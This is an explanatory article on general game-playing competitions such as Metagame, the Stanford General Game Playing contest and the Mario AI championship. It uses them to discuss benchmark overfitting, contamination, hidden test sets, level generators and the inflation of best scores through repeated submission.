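# What general game-playing competitions teach about benchmark overfitting and hidden tests

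## Overfitting, contamination and hidden tests: the terms and the problem

General game-playing competitions are contests in which computer programs play games their programmers have never seen. One long-running series, the General Game Playing Competition, began in 2005. Many more contests each use a single familiar game, such as Ms. Pac-Man or StarCraft. Both kinds work in much the same way. Entrants submit a program (an agent, or controller), the organisers run it, and the scores serve as a benchmark, a common test for comparing artificial intelligence methods. The two kinds differ in how much entrants can prepare.

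Entrants in the Simulated Car Racing Competition wrote a driver for a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator with detailed physics. According to *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the aim was a controller that could cope with tracks its author had not seen, first driving alone for time and then racing other cars. Entrants therefore could not simply memorise the bends. Over more than five years the entries got faster, but *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) judges that they also came to contain more engineering for that one game and "arguably less" general AI and machine learning. Several early drivers relied largely on machine learning, such as neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks by mutation and selection. *General General Game AI* (Togelius and Yannakakis) recounts that drivers made of many hand-written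 racing rules then beat them, and learning kept only a supporting role. Similarly, the winner of several rounds of StarCraft competition consisted almost entirely of hand-crafted strategies with no use outside that game.

The loss of generality here is inferred from how the programs were built, not measured. In *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues guess that the winner of one such contest would do no better than chance in another, even with the same interface. Their guess is plausible, but they were launching a rival kind of contest.

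### When fitting becomes overfitting

Benchmark overfitting means scoring well on a test through features peculiar to that test, without the general ability it is meant to measure. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, uses the term "target distribution" for the whole range of conditions that a test stands in for. Customising a program to the target is fitting, which is always desirable, while customising it to the test at the target's expense is overfitting. Whether the racing drivers overfitted therefore depends on what the races were for. Hand-written racing rules were a good answer if the organisers wanted the best possible TORCS driver, but they made the results unreliable evidence if the aim was to learn which AI methods work.

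A score can be misleading in at least three ways. Training can fit a program to particular test items, a designer can write knowledge of the test into the program, and an entrant can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best.

Fitting to training items is a familiar problem in statistics. An agent that practises on five levels of a game may learn the sequence of moves that wins those five. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the score on training items minus the score on unseen ones. An agent that wins 90% of its practice levels and 50% of new ones has a gap of 40 points. To measure the gap, the evaluator has to hold some items back. Yet Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) for a long time tested agents on the same data they were trained on.

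Contamination is a version of the same fault that can happen without anyone intending it. It means that a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. A language model learns from a large part of the public web, so a test published and discussed there may well be in the data. The evaluator then sees no gap between scores on seen and supposedly unseen items, because the model has trained on both.

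Withholding test items does little against a knowledgeable designer. Togelius (2014), who had started several game AI contests, writes in *Game-based AI competitions* that a researcher usually plays the game for a while, imagines how a program might play it, and then builds and tunes a program for that game, rather than building an AI first and then trying it on the game. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme case using Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A program that contains the best policy from the start will outscore every program that has to learn one. Milder tailoring is harder to spot. A designer with a copy of the simulator can generate unlimited data and try any number of settings, until little in the test is new. Whiteson and colleagues think most of this is unintentional, which is why they want tests that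 would hold up even against a designer who cared only about the score.

Chollet draws the corresponding distinction between system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the program, and developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the program and its developer. An ordinary split between training and test data measures only the first. Intelligence tests written for people fail on machines because the developer can prepare the program for the questions. In the 1960s, for example, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric analogy questions, but its author had worked out their abstract form and coded the solution. Chollet says experimenters can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

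One obvious remedy is to use more games. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe benchmarks that collect as many and as varied problems as possible to discourage specialists. Chollet is unconvinced, since developers who know the list can practise for everything on it. A longer list does make specialisation more laborious, and it lets evaluators check which problems a system fails, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest. A pocket calculator that fails on very large numbers is still a general multiplier, whereas one that can multiply only even numbers is not. Similarly, an agent that wins some hard games and loses many easy ones is probably a specialist.

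### What organisers can hide

Contests with hidden tests commonly divide their items into three sets. Entrants receive the public set and may train on it. The validation set stays on the organisers' server, where entrants can run their entries against it for a provisional score. The organisers use the test set only for the final ranking. The General Video Game AI competition, for example, began in 2014 with ten games in each set and five levels in each game.

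It matters whether the hidden items are levels or games. An unseen level is a new layout under known rules, such as another track in TORCS, while an unseen game has new rules. Hidden levels guard against task-specific overfitting, where a system fits particular known items. They do much less to prevent domain-specific overfitting, where a system fits the whole family of items that a benchmark draws from, and so does well on the hidden ones but not elsewhere. The racing drivers are an example of this if the target was general AI. Chollet classes tests on unseen levels as tests of local generalisation, the handling of new samples from a known distribution. Items are out-of-distribution if they differ in kind, not just in detail, from anything available for training. A new game may qualify, but a maze game with only the colours changed hardly does.

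Making levels by hand is slow, so many contests use a generator, a program that produces levels or games from a random number called a seed. Organisers can reuse a seed to reproduce a level or choose a new seed to get a different one. *The Mario AI championship 2009-2012* explains that Infinite Mario Bros, the clone of Super Mario Bros used in one long-running contest, is called "Infinite" because it has a built-in level generator. To generate whole games, or just to write many of them quickly, organisers also need a game description language, a formal language for stating a game's rules so that a program can read and run them.

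In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues recommended using generators to keep methods from being tuned to a handful of environments. Their fuller paper on evaluation overfitting reports a small experiment with tile coding, a learning technique that divides each observed quantity, such as a car's position, into cells and learns a value for each cell. The designer normally has to specify each quantity's range in advance. The researchers wrote an adaptive version that stretches its cells as new values appear. This ability doesn't help on one fixed problem, because the designer can look up the range. So they took three standard toy problems, including Mountain Car, and used a generator to rescale and distort the observations at random. They tuned each method on 25 generated variants and tested it on 100 new ones. On all three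 problems, the adaptive version clearly beat a version with one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and roughly matched a version given the correct range each time. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up was artificial and designed to favour adaptation, but it shows that a fixed test can fail to measure a skill that improves results on generated variants.

Evaluators who use a generator must decide whether to publish it. If entrants have the generator, they can draw as many practice items as they like, and only the seeds of the test are new to them. They can then fit their agents to the generator, though not to a single level. Whiteson and colleagues see no harm in this when the generator captures exactly what the evaluator cares about, but often it is only a rough approximation, and an agent can excel on it while failing on the real target. Keeping the generator secret and giving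 entrants a fixed sample protects better, but a trusted third party must then hold the generator and run every evaluation. That is feasible for a single contest, though Whiteson and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep it up for the years it takes to compare older methods with newer ones.

### Planning, learning and Monte Carlo tree search

What an agent can do with an unfamiliar game also depends on whether it has a forward model, a simulator that lets it try moves and see their results before it acts. Perez-Liebana's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the General Video Game AI competition, uses this difference to distinguish planning tasks from learning tasks. A planning agent has a forward model and can work out its moves during play, even in a game it has never played. A learning agent has no forward model and must find out how the game works by playing it repeatedly in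 a training phase. Learning agents are therefore more likely to overfit to their practice levels, while overfitting in planning agents is more likely to come from the designer's choices.

Monte Carlo tree search is the planning method that turns up most often in these contests. The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible moves as its branches, and it repeats a short cycle until time runs out. It walks down from the root, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

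average result + C × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and C is a constant. The square root is a bonus for neglected moves. At the edge of the tree the program adds one new position, and from there it plays on, often at random, until the game ends or it reaches a set depth. It then adds the result to the averages of all the moves along the path. Promising moves come to receive most of the simulations, and in the end the program typically plays the move it has tried most.

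That cycle doesn't depend on any particular game, so the method suits contests with hidden games. Variants of it did best in the general contests up to the time when Togelius and Yannakakis wrote, whereas hand-written programs won in racing and StarCraft. A designer can still overfit, because simulations that stop before the game ends need a rule for judging the position reached, and the designer can tune that rule to the kind of game the organisers tend to choose.

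### What a scoreboard does to the best score

The remaining route, repeated submission, works without any knowledge of the hidden items. Suppose 100 entries are equally good, each with a true win rate of 40%, and the organisers measure each on 50 plays (for example, ten games with five levels each, played once per level). The standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves a measured win rate, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. About two thirds of the entries will therefore score between 33% and 47%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 40 + 2.5 × 6.9, or about 57%. On fresh games, that entry would be expected to win about 40%, because it is no better than the others.

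As a general rule, the expected best of k equal entries exceeds their true score by roughly the standard error times √(2 ln k). The rule overestimates, badly so for small k:

| Equal entries (k) | Expected best score | Estimate from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 48% |
| 10 | 51% | 55% |
| 100 | 57% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 66% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of entries and shrinks faster with the number of plays per entry. With 200 plays per entry instead of 50, the standard error halves and the best of 100 entries scores about 49%.

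This arithmetic treats the 50 plays as independent, but they rarely are. An agent that plays a game well may win all five levels, and one that plays it badly may lose all five. In the extreme case, the 50 plays carry no more information than ten, and the expected best score of 100 equal entries rises to about 79%. Adding more games would help, but replaying the same ten would not. Similarity between entries lowers the expected best score, since near-copies of one program share the same good or bad luck.

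The 100 entries need not come from 100 people. One entrant can submit 100 versions and keep the top scorer, and a company can do the same with versions of a language model and publish the best result. This is called adaptive overfitting, which means fitting an entry to a hidden test by submitting repeatedly and using the scores that come back. It is easier when each hidden game is scored separately, because the entrant can keep every change that helped on at least one game. In the 2014 contest that Perez and colleagues describe, entrants could run their programs on the validation games before the deadline and see the results on the website, but they could not run them on the test games. A test set used only once gives an unbiased score for an entry chosen beforehand. The winner's score is still likely to be too high, because it is the highest of several. If ten finalists each had a true win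 rate of 40% and played 50 games, the top score would average about 51%.

Anyone reading the results of such a contest can ask what the organisers hid and what entrants could still fit to. In the car races, the organisers hid the tracks, but entrants could fit to the rest of the simulator, including its physics and the car's sensors.

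## Rules revealed at the start of the match: METAGAME and the General Game Playing competition

Entrants in the TORCS races knew the game but not the tracks. Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, proposed a contest he called Metagame, in which programs would receive the rules of several unfamiliar games once the tournament had begun. They would then play these games against each other without help from their programmers.

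In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) gives the usual reason for testing AI on games, that a program that thinks better should win more often, but objects that this holds only if the program does the thinking. In most research of the time, a person studied the game first and wrote the results into the program, so the wins might reflect the programmer's intelligence rather than the program's.

He makes the point with a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each win against strong opponents. If the game turned out to be chess, experts in computer game playing could hand over Deep Thought, a leading chess program of the day. For an unfamiliar game, they could recommend a fast search through the possible moves. But search needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position,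 and the researcher would have to work out alone what makes a position good. Building a database of every position also requires analyzing the game, because someone must decide how to list the positions and which ones are impossible or duplicates.

Pell thought that learning programs had not escaped the problem either, since most of them learned from strong opponents. His example is the passed pawn, a chess pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. It is valuable because it may reach the far side and become a queen, but that takes many careful moves. Two beginners would rarely see it happen by accident, so neither would learn that a passed pawn is valuable. This part of the argument no longer holds, because AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, overtook the best specialised chess programs after training only against itself. With enough computing time, this kind of training would even be a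 fair answer to the researcher's dilemma, though not for a program that gets the rules a minute before its first move.

### A generator for chess-like games

New games can come from human designers or from a generator program. Pell saw one advantage in human designers, who could try out their games beforehand, but he preferred a public generator because entrants would otherwise have to guess what the designers might think up. The weakness of this open arrangement, as Whiteson and colleagues later described, is that entrants can fit their programs to the generator even though the test games are new. As a safeguard, Pell wanted a class of games so diverse that nobody could analyse every member in advance.

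Pell chose symmetric chess-like games, a class that covers most aspects of chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) describes how the generator builds a game. The generator starts with a list of piece names that have no properties yet, so the rules for one piece can refer to any other. For example, a piece might capture only by jumping over two pieces of another type.

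The generator then works through a grammar, a set of templates for what a game description may contain, and makes a weighted random choice wherever the grammar allows more than one option. Under Pell's published weights, a movement is a leap (straight to a square) with probability 0.4, a ride (repeated leaps over empty squares) with probability 0.4, and a hop (over other pieces) with probability 0.2. The generator chooses the board, the methods of capture, the promotions and the goals in a similar way. A player's goal may be to remove certain pieces, bring a piece to a certain square, or leave one side without a move.

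Other weights control complexity. After each kind of movement it gives a piece, the generator stops with probability p and otherwise adds another, so a piece has exactly k kinds of movement with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). If p were 0.7, 70% of pieces would have one kind, 21% two, and 9% three or more. Long descriptions are possible, but their probability falls exponentially with length.

The generator writes all the rules from white's side and rotates them for black. On a board with X files and Y ranks, white's square (x, y) corresponds to black's square (X − x + 1, Y − y + 1), and a step of (dx, dy) becomes (−dx, −dy). This makes a fair game more likely, although moving first can still be an advantage. The generator also screens out some trivial games, such as those whose goal is to put a piece where it already stands, but it does not check that anyone can win, which Pell left to the players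 as part of the analysis he wanted programs to do.

One generated game, which Pell named Turncoat-Chess, has a five-by-five board and three types of piece: slugs, termites and fireflies. A player wins by having no legal move at the start of a turn. Termites and fireflies change sides when they are promoted, so the obvious plan is to capture your own pieces with a single firefly and then promote it, which gives it to the opponent. Pell analysed the game for about 20 minutes and found that the opponent can spoil this plan by promoting pieces into slugs and handing them over, since slugs are hard to get rid of. A program designed to treat having more pieces as an advantage would therefore pursue the wrong goal in this game.

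Under Pell's scheme, a program would be written for a known class of games but would receive the particular rules only at the tournament. He suggested 24 hours to analyse the rules, 20 minutes to play each game, and three minutes to reflect between games.

Pell's own entrant, METAGAMER, read the rules of a game, derived an evaluation function from them, and passed it to an ordinary search program. Among other things, it calculated how much each piece was worth. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) reports that these values resembled those that experts use in known games. METAGAMER played new games competitively without learning from experience, and Pell's experiments showed that its built-in knowledge helped on games he had not known beforehand. The opposition was modest, since Pell's suggested baselines were a program that moved at random and programs that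 searched with one or two simple heuristics, such as counting pieces or available moves.

The individual games were new to Pell, METAGAMER's author, but he had defined their class, written the generator and chosen the player's general knowledge. The results therefore support generality within symmetric chess-like games and not much beyond them. A reader of his newsgroup announcement suggested the harder test of picking chess variants at random from a magazine issue that listed more than 600. Pell replied that it would be fun, but that his grammar could not easily represent the peculiarities of many games. It could not even express castling. In *Metagame and General Game Playing*, a page on a website about game learning, Jay praises the idea but calls the class ad hoc, with a long definition full of special cases.

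### Rules written as logic

The General Game Playing competition, which Stanford's Computational Logic Group organised from 2005, dropped the restriction to chess-like games. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes its aim as producing programs that learn to play a wide variety of games given only the rules. The first contest took place at the annual conference of AAAI, the American association for AI research, with a $10,000 prize. Pell helped launch the competition.

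The organisers wrote the rules in GDL, a game description language based on logic. A position is a list of facts, and the rules define which facts are true at the start, which moves a player may make, and which facts will be true afterwards. These lines come from a description of tic-tac-toe, where R stands for any row, C for any column and P for any player:

```
init(cell(1,1,blank))
legal(P, mark(R,C)) <= true(cell(R,C,blank)) & true(control(P))
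next(cell(R,C,x))   <= does(white, mark(R,C))
terminal            <= line(x)
goal(white, 100)    <= line(x)
```

The first line makes the top-left cell blank at the start. The second lets a player mark a blank cell on their turn. The third puts an x in the cell that white has just marked. The last two end the game when there is a line of x's and give white the full score of 100. A complete description also needs a rule that keeps old marks on the board, because a fact is false in the next position unless a rule makes it true. Genesereth and Björnsson say that tic-tac-toe takes under 50 lines of GDL, and chess or checkers several hundred.

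In GDL, only words such as "init", "legal" and "true" have a fixed meaning. Whoever writes the game description invents the others, such as "cell", "mark" and "line". GDL has no built-in notion of a board, a piece or a row, so a program can use these concepts only if it infers them from the pattern of the rules. The program does have an exact forward model, because it can apply the rules to any position and any set of moves. The original GDL covers only finite games without chance or hidden information, in which all players move at once. It can still describe turn-taking games by letting the waiting player make an empty move. Arcade games later got their own language, VGDL.

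A program called the game manager runs each match. It sends every player a start message with the player's role, the rules and two time limits. The start clock sets how long the players may study the rules before play begins, and the play clock sets how long they have for each move. A sample match from 2005 has 90 seconds on the start clock and 30 on the play clock. At each step the manager collects the moves, checks that they are legal, works out the new position and tells every player what the others did. If a player's time runs out, the manager picks an arbitrary legal move for it. The match ends when the terminal rule is satisfied, and the goal rules determine the scores.

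The ninety-second start clock was much shorter than the 24 hours Pell had suggested. It kept human programmers from adapting their programs to the game, but it also left the programs little time to learn, so the format favoured programs that could plan well immediately.

### Where the games came from

Pell had left the choice of games to a generator. Genesereth and Björnsson report that in the new contest the organisers composed and selected the games themselves. Many were variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The preliminary rounds included single-player puzzles and games for several players, but the playoffs used only two-player games because they matched programs in pairs. Entrants could not know the next game in advance, but they could make a good guess at what kind of game it would be.

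AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010), the official page for that year's contest, promises "previously unseen games". By 2014, many of the games had been seen before. One of the developers of Sancho, that year's winner, wrote in *(Who ate all the pies?)* (2014) that many of the games had a marked bias towards one player, usually the one who moved first. Entrants knew about the bias from Tiltyard, a public server that hosted matches between general game-playing programs and published statistics. The organisers tried to compensate by having the programs play such a game twice, with the sides swapped, and each program often won when it had the favoured side. A third game then settled the round, and it was usually one that Tiltyard did not offer, so entrants had no public record of it to study.

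A program can exploit a reused game only if it can recognise it. In 2005 the organisers withheld the games' names and sent only the rules. They could also obfuscate the rules by replacing "cell" and "mark" throughout with nonsense words. This leaves the logic unchanged, but a program that looks for the word "cell" finds nothing. Genesereth and Björnsson's history of the contest does not mention this practice.

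A program could still recognize an obfuscated game it has seen before by comparing the structure of the rules. It can turn each description into a graph, with a node for each rule and symbol and links that record where each symbol appears. It labels the nodes for GDL's fixed keywords and leaves the nodes for invented names blank. If it can match the nodes of two graphs so that all labels and links agree, the two descriptions are the same apart from names and order, and whatever it has stored about the old game applies to the new one.

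This rule-graph matching fails when someone writes the same game in a different way. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a three-by-three magic square shows that this is tic-tac-toe, but the rules mention no rows or columns, so the graphs would not match. With a variant such as cylindrical checkers, the match is only partial, and the program has to decide which of its old lessons still hold. The thesis *Automated domain analysis and transfer learning in general game playing* examines how a program can extract useful features from a game's rules and how it can apply what it learned in one game to another. In their review of what had made players stronger by 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson do not credit any of the progress to recognizing known games.

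### From borrowed heuristics to simulation

The first entrants used heuristics that make sense in many games. Genesereth and Björnsson list three: mobility (having many legal moves), inverse mobility (leaving the opponent few), and goal proximity (preferring positions that resemble a winning one). A tic-tac-toe program that used goal proximity would value two x's in a row because they meet two of the three conditions for a line. These heuristics beat random play but fail in some games, as one would expect from Turncoat-Chess.

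Jim Clune's Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, used the start clock to play practice games and weighted each heuristic by how well it suited the game, judging from the results. This method failed badly in the final game of the 2006 contest, a variant of checkers in which a player who can capture must do so. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do that was to offer up its own pieces, usually with no chance of recapture. Fluxplayer, another program built on general heuristics, won the title.

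CadiaPlayer won in 2007 with Monte Carlo tree search, and nearly every later player used some version of it. Genesereth and Björnsson call it the most significant improvement in the field. Björnsson was one of CadiaPlayer's two developers, so he was not a neutral judge, but his rivals' adoption of the method supports the claim. The method suited the contest because GDL games always end. A simulation can run to the last position and read the score from the goal rules, so the program can do without an evaluation function. That leaves the designer one less place to put assumptions about what the organisers like.

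| Program | Developers | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Cluneplayer | Jim Clune | 2005 |
| Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher | 2006 |
| CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson | 2007, 2008, 2012 |
| Ary | Jean Méhat | 2009, 2010 |
| TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber | 2011, 2013 |
| Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose | 2014 |
| Galvanise | Richard Emslie | 2015 |
| WoodStock | Éric Piette | 2016 |

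The list of winners is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a program beats every rival in 60% of games, with no draws. It wins a best-of-three round about 65% of the time, but a simple knockout of eight programs requires three such wins in a row, which it manages only 27% of the time. If a single game decides each round, as the Sancho developer complained, the figure falls to 22%. An average program would have a 12.5% chance. Even CadiaPlayer's three titles in the six contests from 2007 to 2012 could be luck. If the same eight equally good programs had met in the playoffs every year, some program would have won at least three of the six titles about 23% of the time. The organisers reduced the luck around 2011 by giving losers a second chance. The case for Monte Carlo tree search therefore rests more on its spread among players, and on Genesereth and Björnsson's judgement that players as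 a whole began to perform at a high level, than on who won.

Programs also improved in ways that are harder to classify as general. For example, GDL is slow to interpret, so entrants translated the rules into faster code. This could speed up a player by orders of magnitude on any GDL game, but it doesn't help with anything else.

Factoring means splitting a game into independent parts. Suppose a game consists of two separate games played side by side, with nine possible moves in one and seven in the other. A program that treats them as a single game faces 9 × 7 = 63 combinations at every step, and almost 16 million sequences four steps deep. If it factors the game, it can search the two parts separately, with 9⁴ + 7⁴ = 8,962 sequences in all. Many real problems can be split this way, so factoring is a general method. But how much it helps in the contest depends on how many such games the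 organisers write, and Genesereth and Björnsson say the competition had "just begun" to emphasise them. Researchers had published factoring algorithms by 2013, but no entrant had yet used them effectively in competition.

One way to separate general skill from fit to the organisers' taste would be to test the winners on games from a different source, as the newsgroup reader had proposed for METAGAMER. The closest the contest came to this was a yearly demonstration match between the winning program and a person, but each was a single match on the organisers' own games. The person won the first and lost every later one up to 2012. Results within the contest also depended on the mix of games. The Polish program MINI-Player finished seventh in 2012 but, according to the MINI-Player paper *General Game Playing*, missed the final day in 2013 after trouble with single-player games, which the playoffs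 did not use.

Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledge that the technology had not found wide use outside general game playing. They name three harder versions of the task. In one, players know the rules but not all of the facts, as in card games. In another, players see examples of play and have to work out the rules. In the hardest, which they call "really general game playing", a program has only sensors, ways to act, and a meter that shows how well it is doing. CadiaPlayer and its successors simulated moves with the exact rules they had received, so their wins are no evidence about how they would do in the last two versions.

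### The end of the contest, and Ludii

The organisers suspended the competition after 2016. The usual explanation is that it had achieved its goal of getting more people to work on general game playing. It had enough entrants, with a usual field of 10 to 15 and, according to MINI-Player's page, a record 49 in 2014. A free online course on general game playing may explain some of the increase. Genesereth and his colleagues had planned the course for 2013, partly to prepare students for the competition.

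GDL's limits had also become a problem. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) describe general game playing systems as often inefficient and somewhat specialised to one class of games. They compare two faster alternatives to GDL, Regular Boardgames and Ludii. They have a stake in the comparison because they helped to build Ludii, and Éric Piette had also written WoodStock, the last winner of the Stanford contest. Ludii's developers have since run AI contests on it, which are the nearest thing to a successor to the Stanford contest.

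Ludii describes games in larger units than GDL does. These units, which its designers call ludemes, stand for familiar elements of games, so people can read descriptions easily and more quickly write many varied games, including old ones that few people still play. Programs also have less to work out than under GDL, where they must infer from bare logic that a game has a board, and they can recognise a known game more easily. Because the library of games is public, entrants can practise on everything in it, so a contest that draws on the library tests breadth across known games. To test programs on unseen games, the organisers still have to write new ones and keep them secret until the match.

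## Levels generated from a known program: the Mario AI competition

In the Mario AI competition, which ran from 2009 to 2012, entrants could download the program that generated the test levels. Julian Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy built the contest on Infinite Mario Bros, Markus Persson's clone of Super Mario Bros. The player runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level towards an exit on the far right, collecting coins and avoiding enemies and gaps. Pell had wanted a public generator for the rules of his games, but this one generated only levels, and the rules stayed the same.

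### How the generator builds a level

The generator works from left to right. It puts down one section of level, picks the next at random, and carries on until the level is long enough for an exit. The game's source code has five kinds of section, each with a weight, and the chance of picking a kind is its weight divided by the total. At difficulty setting d, the weights are 20 for flat ground, 10 for hills, 2 + d for pipes, 2d for gaps and 5d − 10 for cannons (or zero, where that is negative). The mix therefore changes a good deal with difficulty:

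| Difficulty | Flat ground | Hills | Pipes | Gaps | Cannons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 31% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 43% | 22% | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 39% |

Higher settings also bring more enemies and more dangerous ones.

A new seed changes the order of the sections and their details, but not the weights or any fixed rules. *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching* (2020) gives the example that gaps are never more than five tiles wide, because wider ones would be too hard to jump. An entrant could tune a program to jump only gaps of up to five tiles, and no seed would test it on wider ones.

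### The 2009 contest

Every 40 milliseconds of game time, an entrant's program received a 22-by-22 grid showing the area around Mario, plus a few other facts, and returned one of 16 actions. The organisers ran each entry on 40 levels generated from seeds the entrants had not seen, and scored it by how far it got towards the exits.

Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won against 14 other entries. In the published results, his program and Peter Lawford's both cleared all 40 levels, and Baumgarten's won on a tie-break, the amount of game time left. Andy Sloane's program cleared 38. All three used a search method called A*. The next best entry, a set of hand-written rules, cleared 11. No entry that relied on evolution or neural networks cleared more than eight, and the best of them covered little more than a quarter of the winner's distance.

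A* repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

Baumgarten's program searched for the fastest route, estimating the remaining time as how long Mario would need to reach the right edge of the visible area at full speed. The search needed some such guide because, with 16 actions and 25 decisions a second, there are 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰, ways to play a single second. But when Mario can cross a level by heading right, the estimate is nearly correct almost everywhere, and the search has little to work out except when to jump and how to get past enemies.

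The search also needed a forward model, which the contest did not supply, so Baumgarten copied the game's physics from the public source code into his own program. The organisers had removed all randomness from the game, so a simulated jump would end where the real one did. *The Mario AI championship 2009-2012*, the organisers' account, reports that Baumgarten's program always ran and always jumped off a platform at the last pixel.

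So the program was closely fitted to Infinite Mario Bros, but it had not trained on any levels, and its generalisation gap between old and new seeds should have been close to zero. The results are also a poor comparison of search with learning, because a program that had learned to respond directly to the grid was competing against programs that carried a working copy of the game. Some potential rivals never entered because Baumgarten's YouTube video of his program, which about a million people watched, made them think they had no chance.

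Baumgarten's program cleared all 40 levels, so one can be fairly confident that it would fail on fewer than 7.2% of the levels the generator can produce at the contest's settings. A program with a 7.2% failure rate would have a 5% chance of clearing 40 random levels. This inference is sound because the levels came from new seeds, and it would hold even if every entrant had read the generator's code. But it applies only to that generator at those settings.

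### Dead ends

Because the top programs had perfect scores, the organisers needed a harder test for 2010. They had noticed that none of the programs could handle dead ends, where the level forks and the player can't tell beforehand which branch leads nowhere. They changed the generator to produce levels with dead ends.

A* can solve these levels if it has unlimited time. Suppose the lower branch of a fork stops at a wall after 15 tiles. Mario has to run back 15 tiles and then cover the same distance again on the upper branch, so from the wall the true route is about 30 tiles longer than the estimate implies. A* does not turn back until it has tried everything that looks faster, including every way of waiting, hopping or shuffling near the wall that wastes less time than running 30 tiles. There are so many combinations that in practice a straightforward version of A* runs out of time.

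All the programs based purely on search did worse in 2010 than such programs had the year before, and none of the nine entries cleared every level. The winner was REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine. Before the contest, an evolutionary algorithm produced rules for REALM's high-level behaviour, and during play A* planned how to carry them out. This combination makes sense for dead ends because a rule can set a new destination and leave A* with a short, easy search.

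The 2010 contest is good evidence that the perfect scores of 2009 had depended on the generator making levels where heading right was enough. Once it no longer was, the same game with the same physics became much harder for the same method. The contest was not a neutral test of the 2009 programs, because the organisers had looked for something those programs couldn't do and then added it. REALM's win also doesn't show that learning had overtaken search, because REALM used both.

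As with the racing drivers, whether the 2009 winner was overfitted depends on what the competition was meant to measure. In Nintendo's original game, the screen does not scroll back to the left, and a player can finish most levels by heading right. The 2009 generator was therefore a reasonable test of skill at Super Mario Bros, and Baumgarten's estimate was sensibly fitted to that game. But the generator left out a common kind of problem, so programs that could not solve it scored too high for a test of skill at platform games in general, or of AI methods.

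*MarioGPT* (2023), which introduces a language model that writes Mario levels from text descriptions, used Baumgarten's program to test whether generated levels were playable, choosing it because of its performance in 2009. The program played each of 250 levels five times. This is a fair check for ordinary levels, but the program could fail to finish a level with a long dead end even if a person would find the way through.

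### Ten thousand attempts at one level

Programs that learned while playing had done badly in 2009, and in 2010 the organisers gave them their own contest, the learning track. Each program played one level 10,000 times, and only its 10,001st attempt counted. The organisers reasoned that a good program should be able to clear a level it has never seen, but that it usually needs to know the level in advance to clear it in the shortest time with the highest score.

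That much practice was practical because the contest software could run thousands of times faster than the original game. If an attempt lasts a minute of game time, 10,000 attempts take about a week at normal speed but five minutes at 2,000 times that speed, not counting the program's own computing time.

Memorising the test level was the task in the learning track, although it would have invalidated the results of the gameplay track. A program could legitimately have won by storing the best sequence of moves for its level, even if it could do nothing else. The score measures how well a program improves with practice on one level and does not predict how it would perform on the next. Only four programs entered. A version of REALM won, this time with its evolutionary algorithm still running during the 10,000 attempts.

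### How many levels a learning program needs

Neither track showed whether a program could learn from some levels and then play others well without a simulator. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) write that this was still unclear 17 years after the first contest. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The levels came from a newer generator than Persson's, and they kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. They rewarded the "runner" agent only for getting through the level, the "killer" also for killing enemies, and the "collector" also for collecting coins and power-ups.

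| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The figures are the share of test levels won. A hundred levels would be a generous public set for most contests but were far too few here. The killer won a smaller share after training on 50,000 levels than on 10,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest this may be because total training time was the same for every set, so an agent with more levels practised less on each, and fighting enemies may take more practice than avoiding them.

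The scoring was lenient, because an agent won a level if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If all levels were equally hard and attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded on only about 10% of attempts would win 64.8% of levels. Levels differ in difficulty, so the true rate is probably higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the published percentages. Either way, these agents were much less reliable than Baumgarten's program was on its own levels. That program needed no training levels, but it did need a fast and accurate simulator, which, as Arimura and colleagues point out, most games do not provide.

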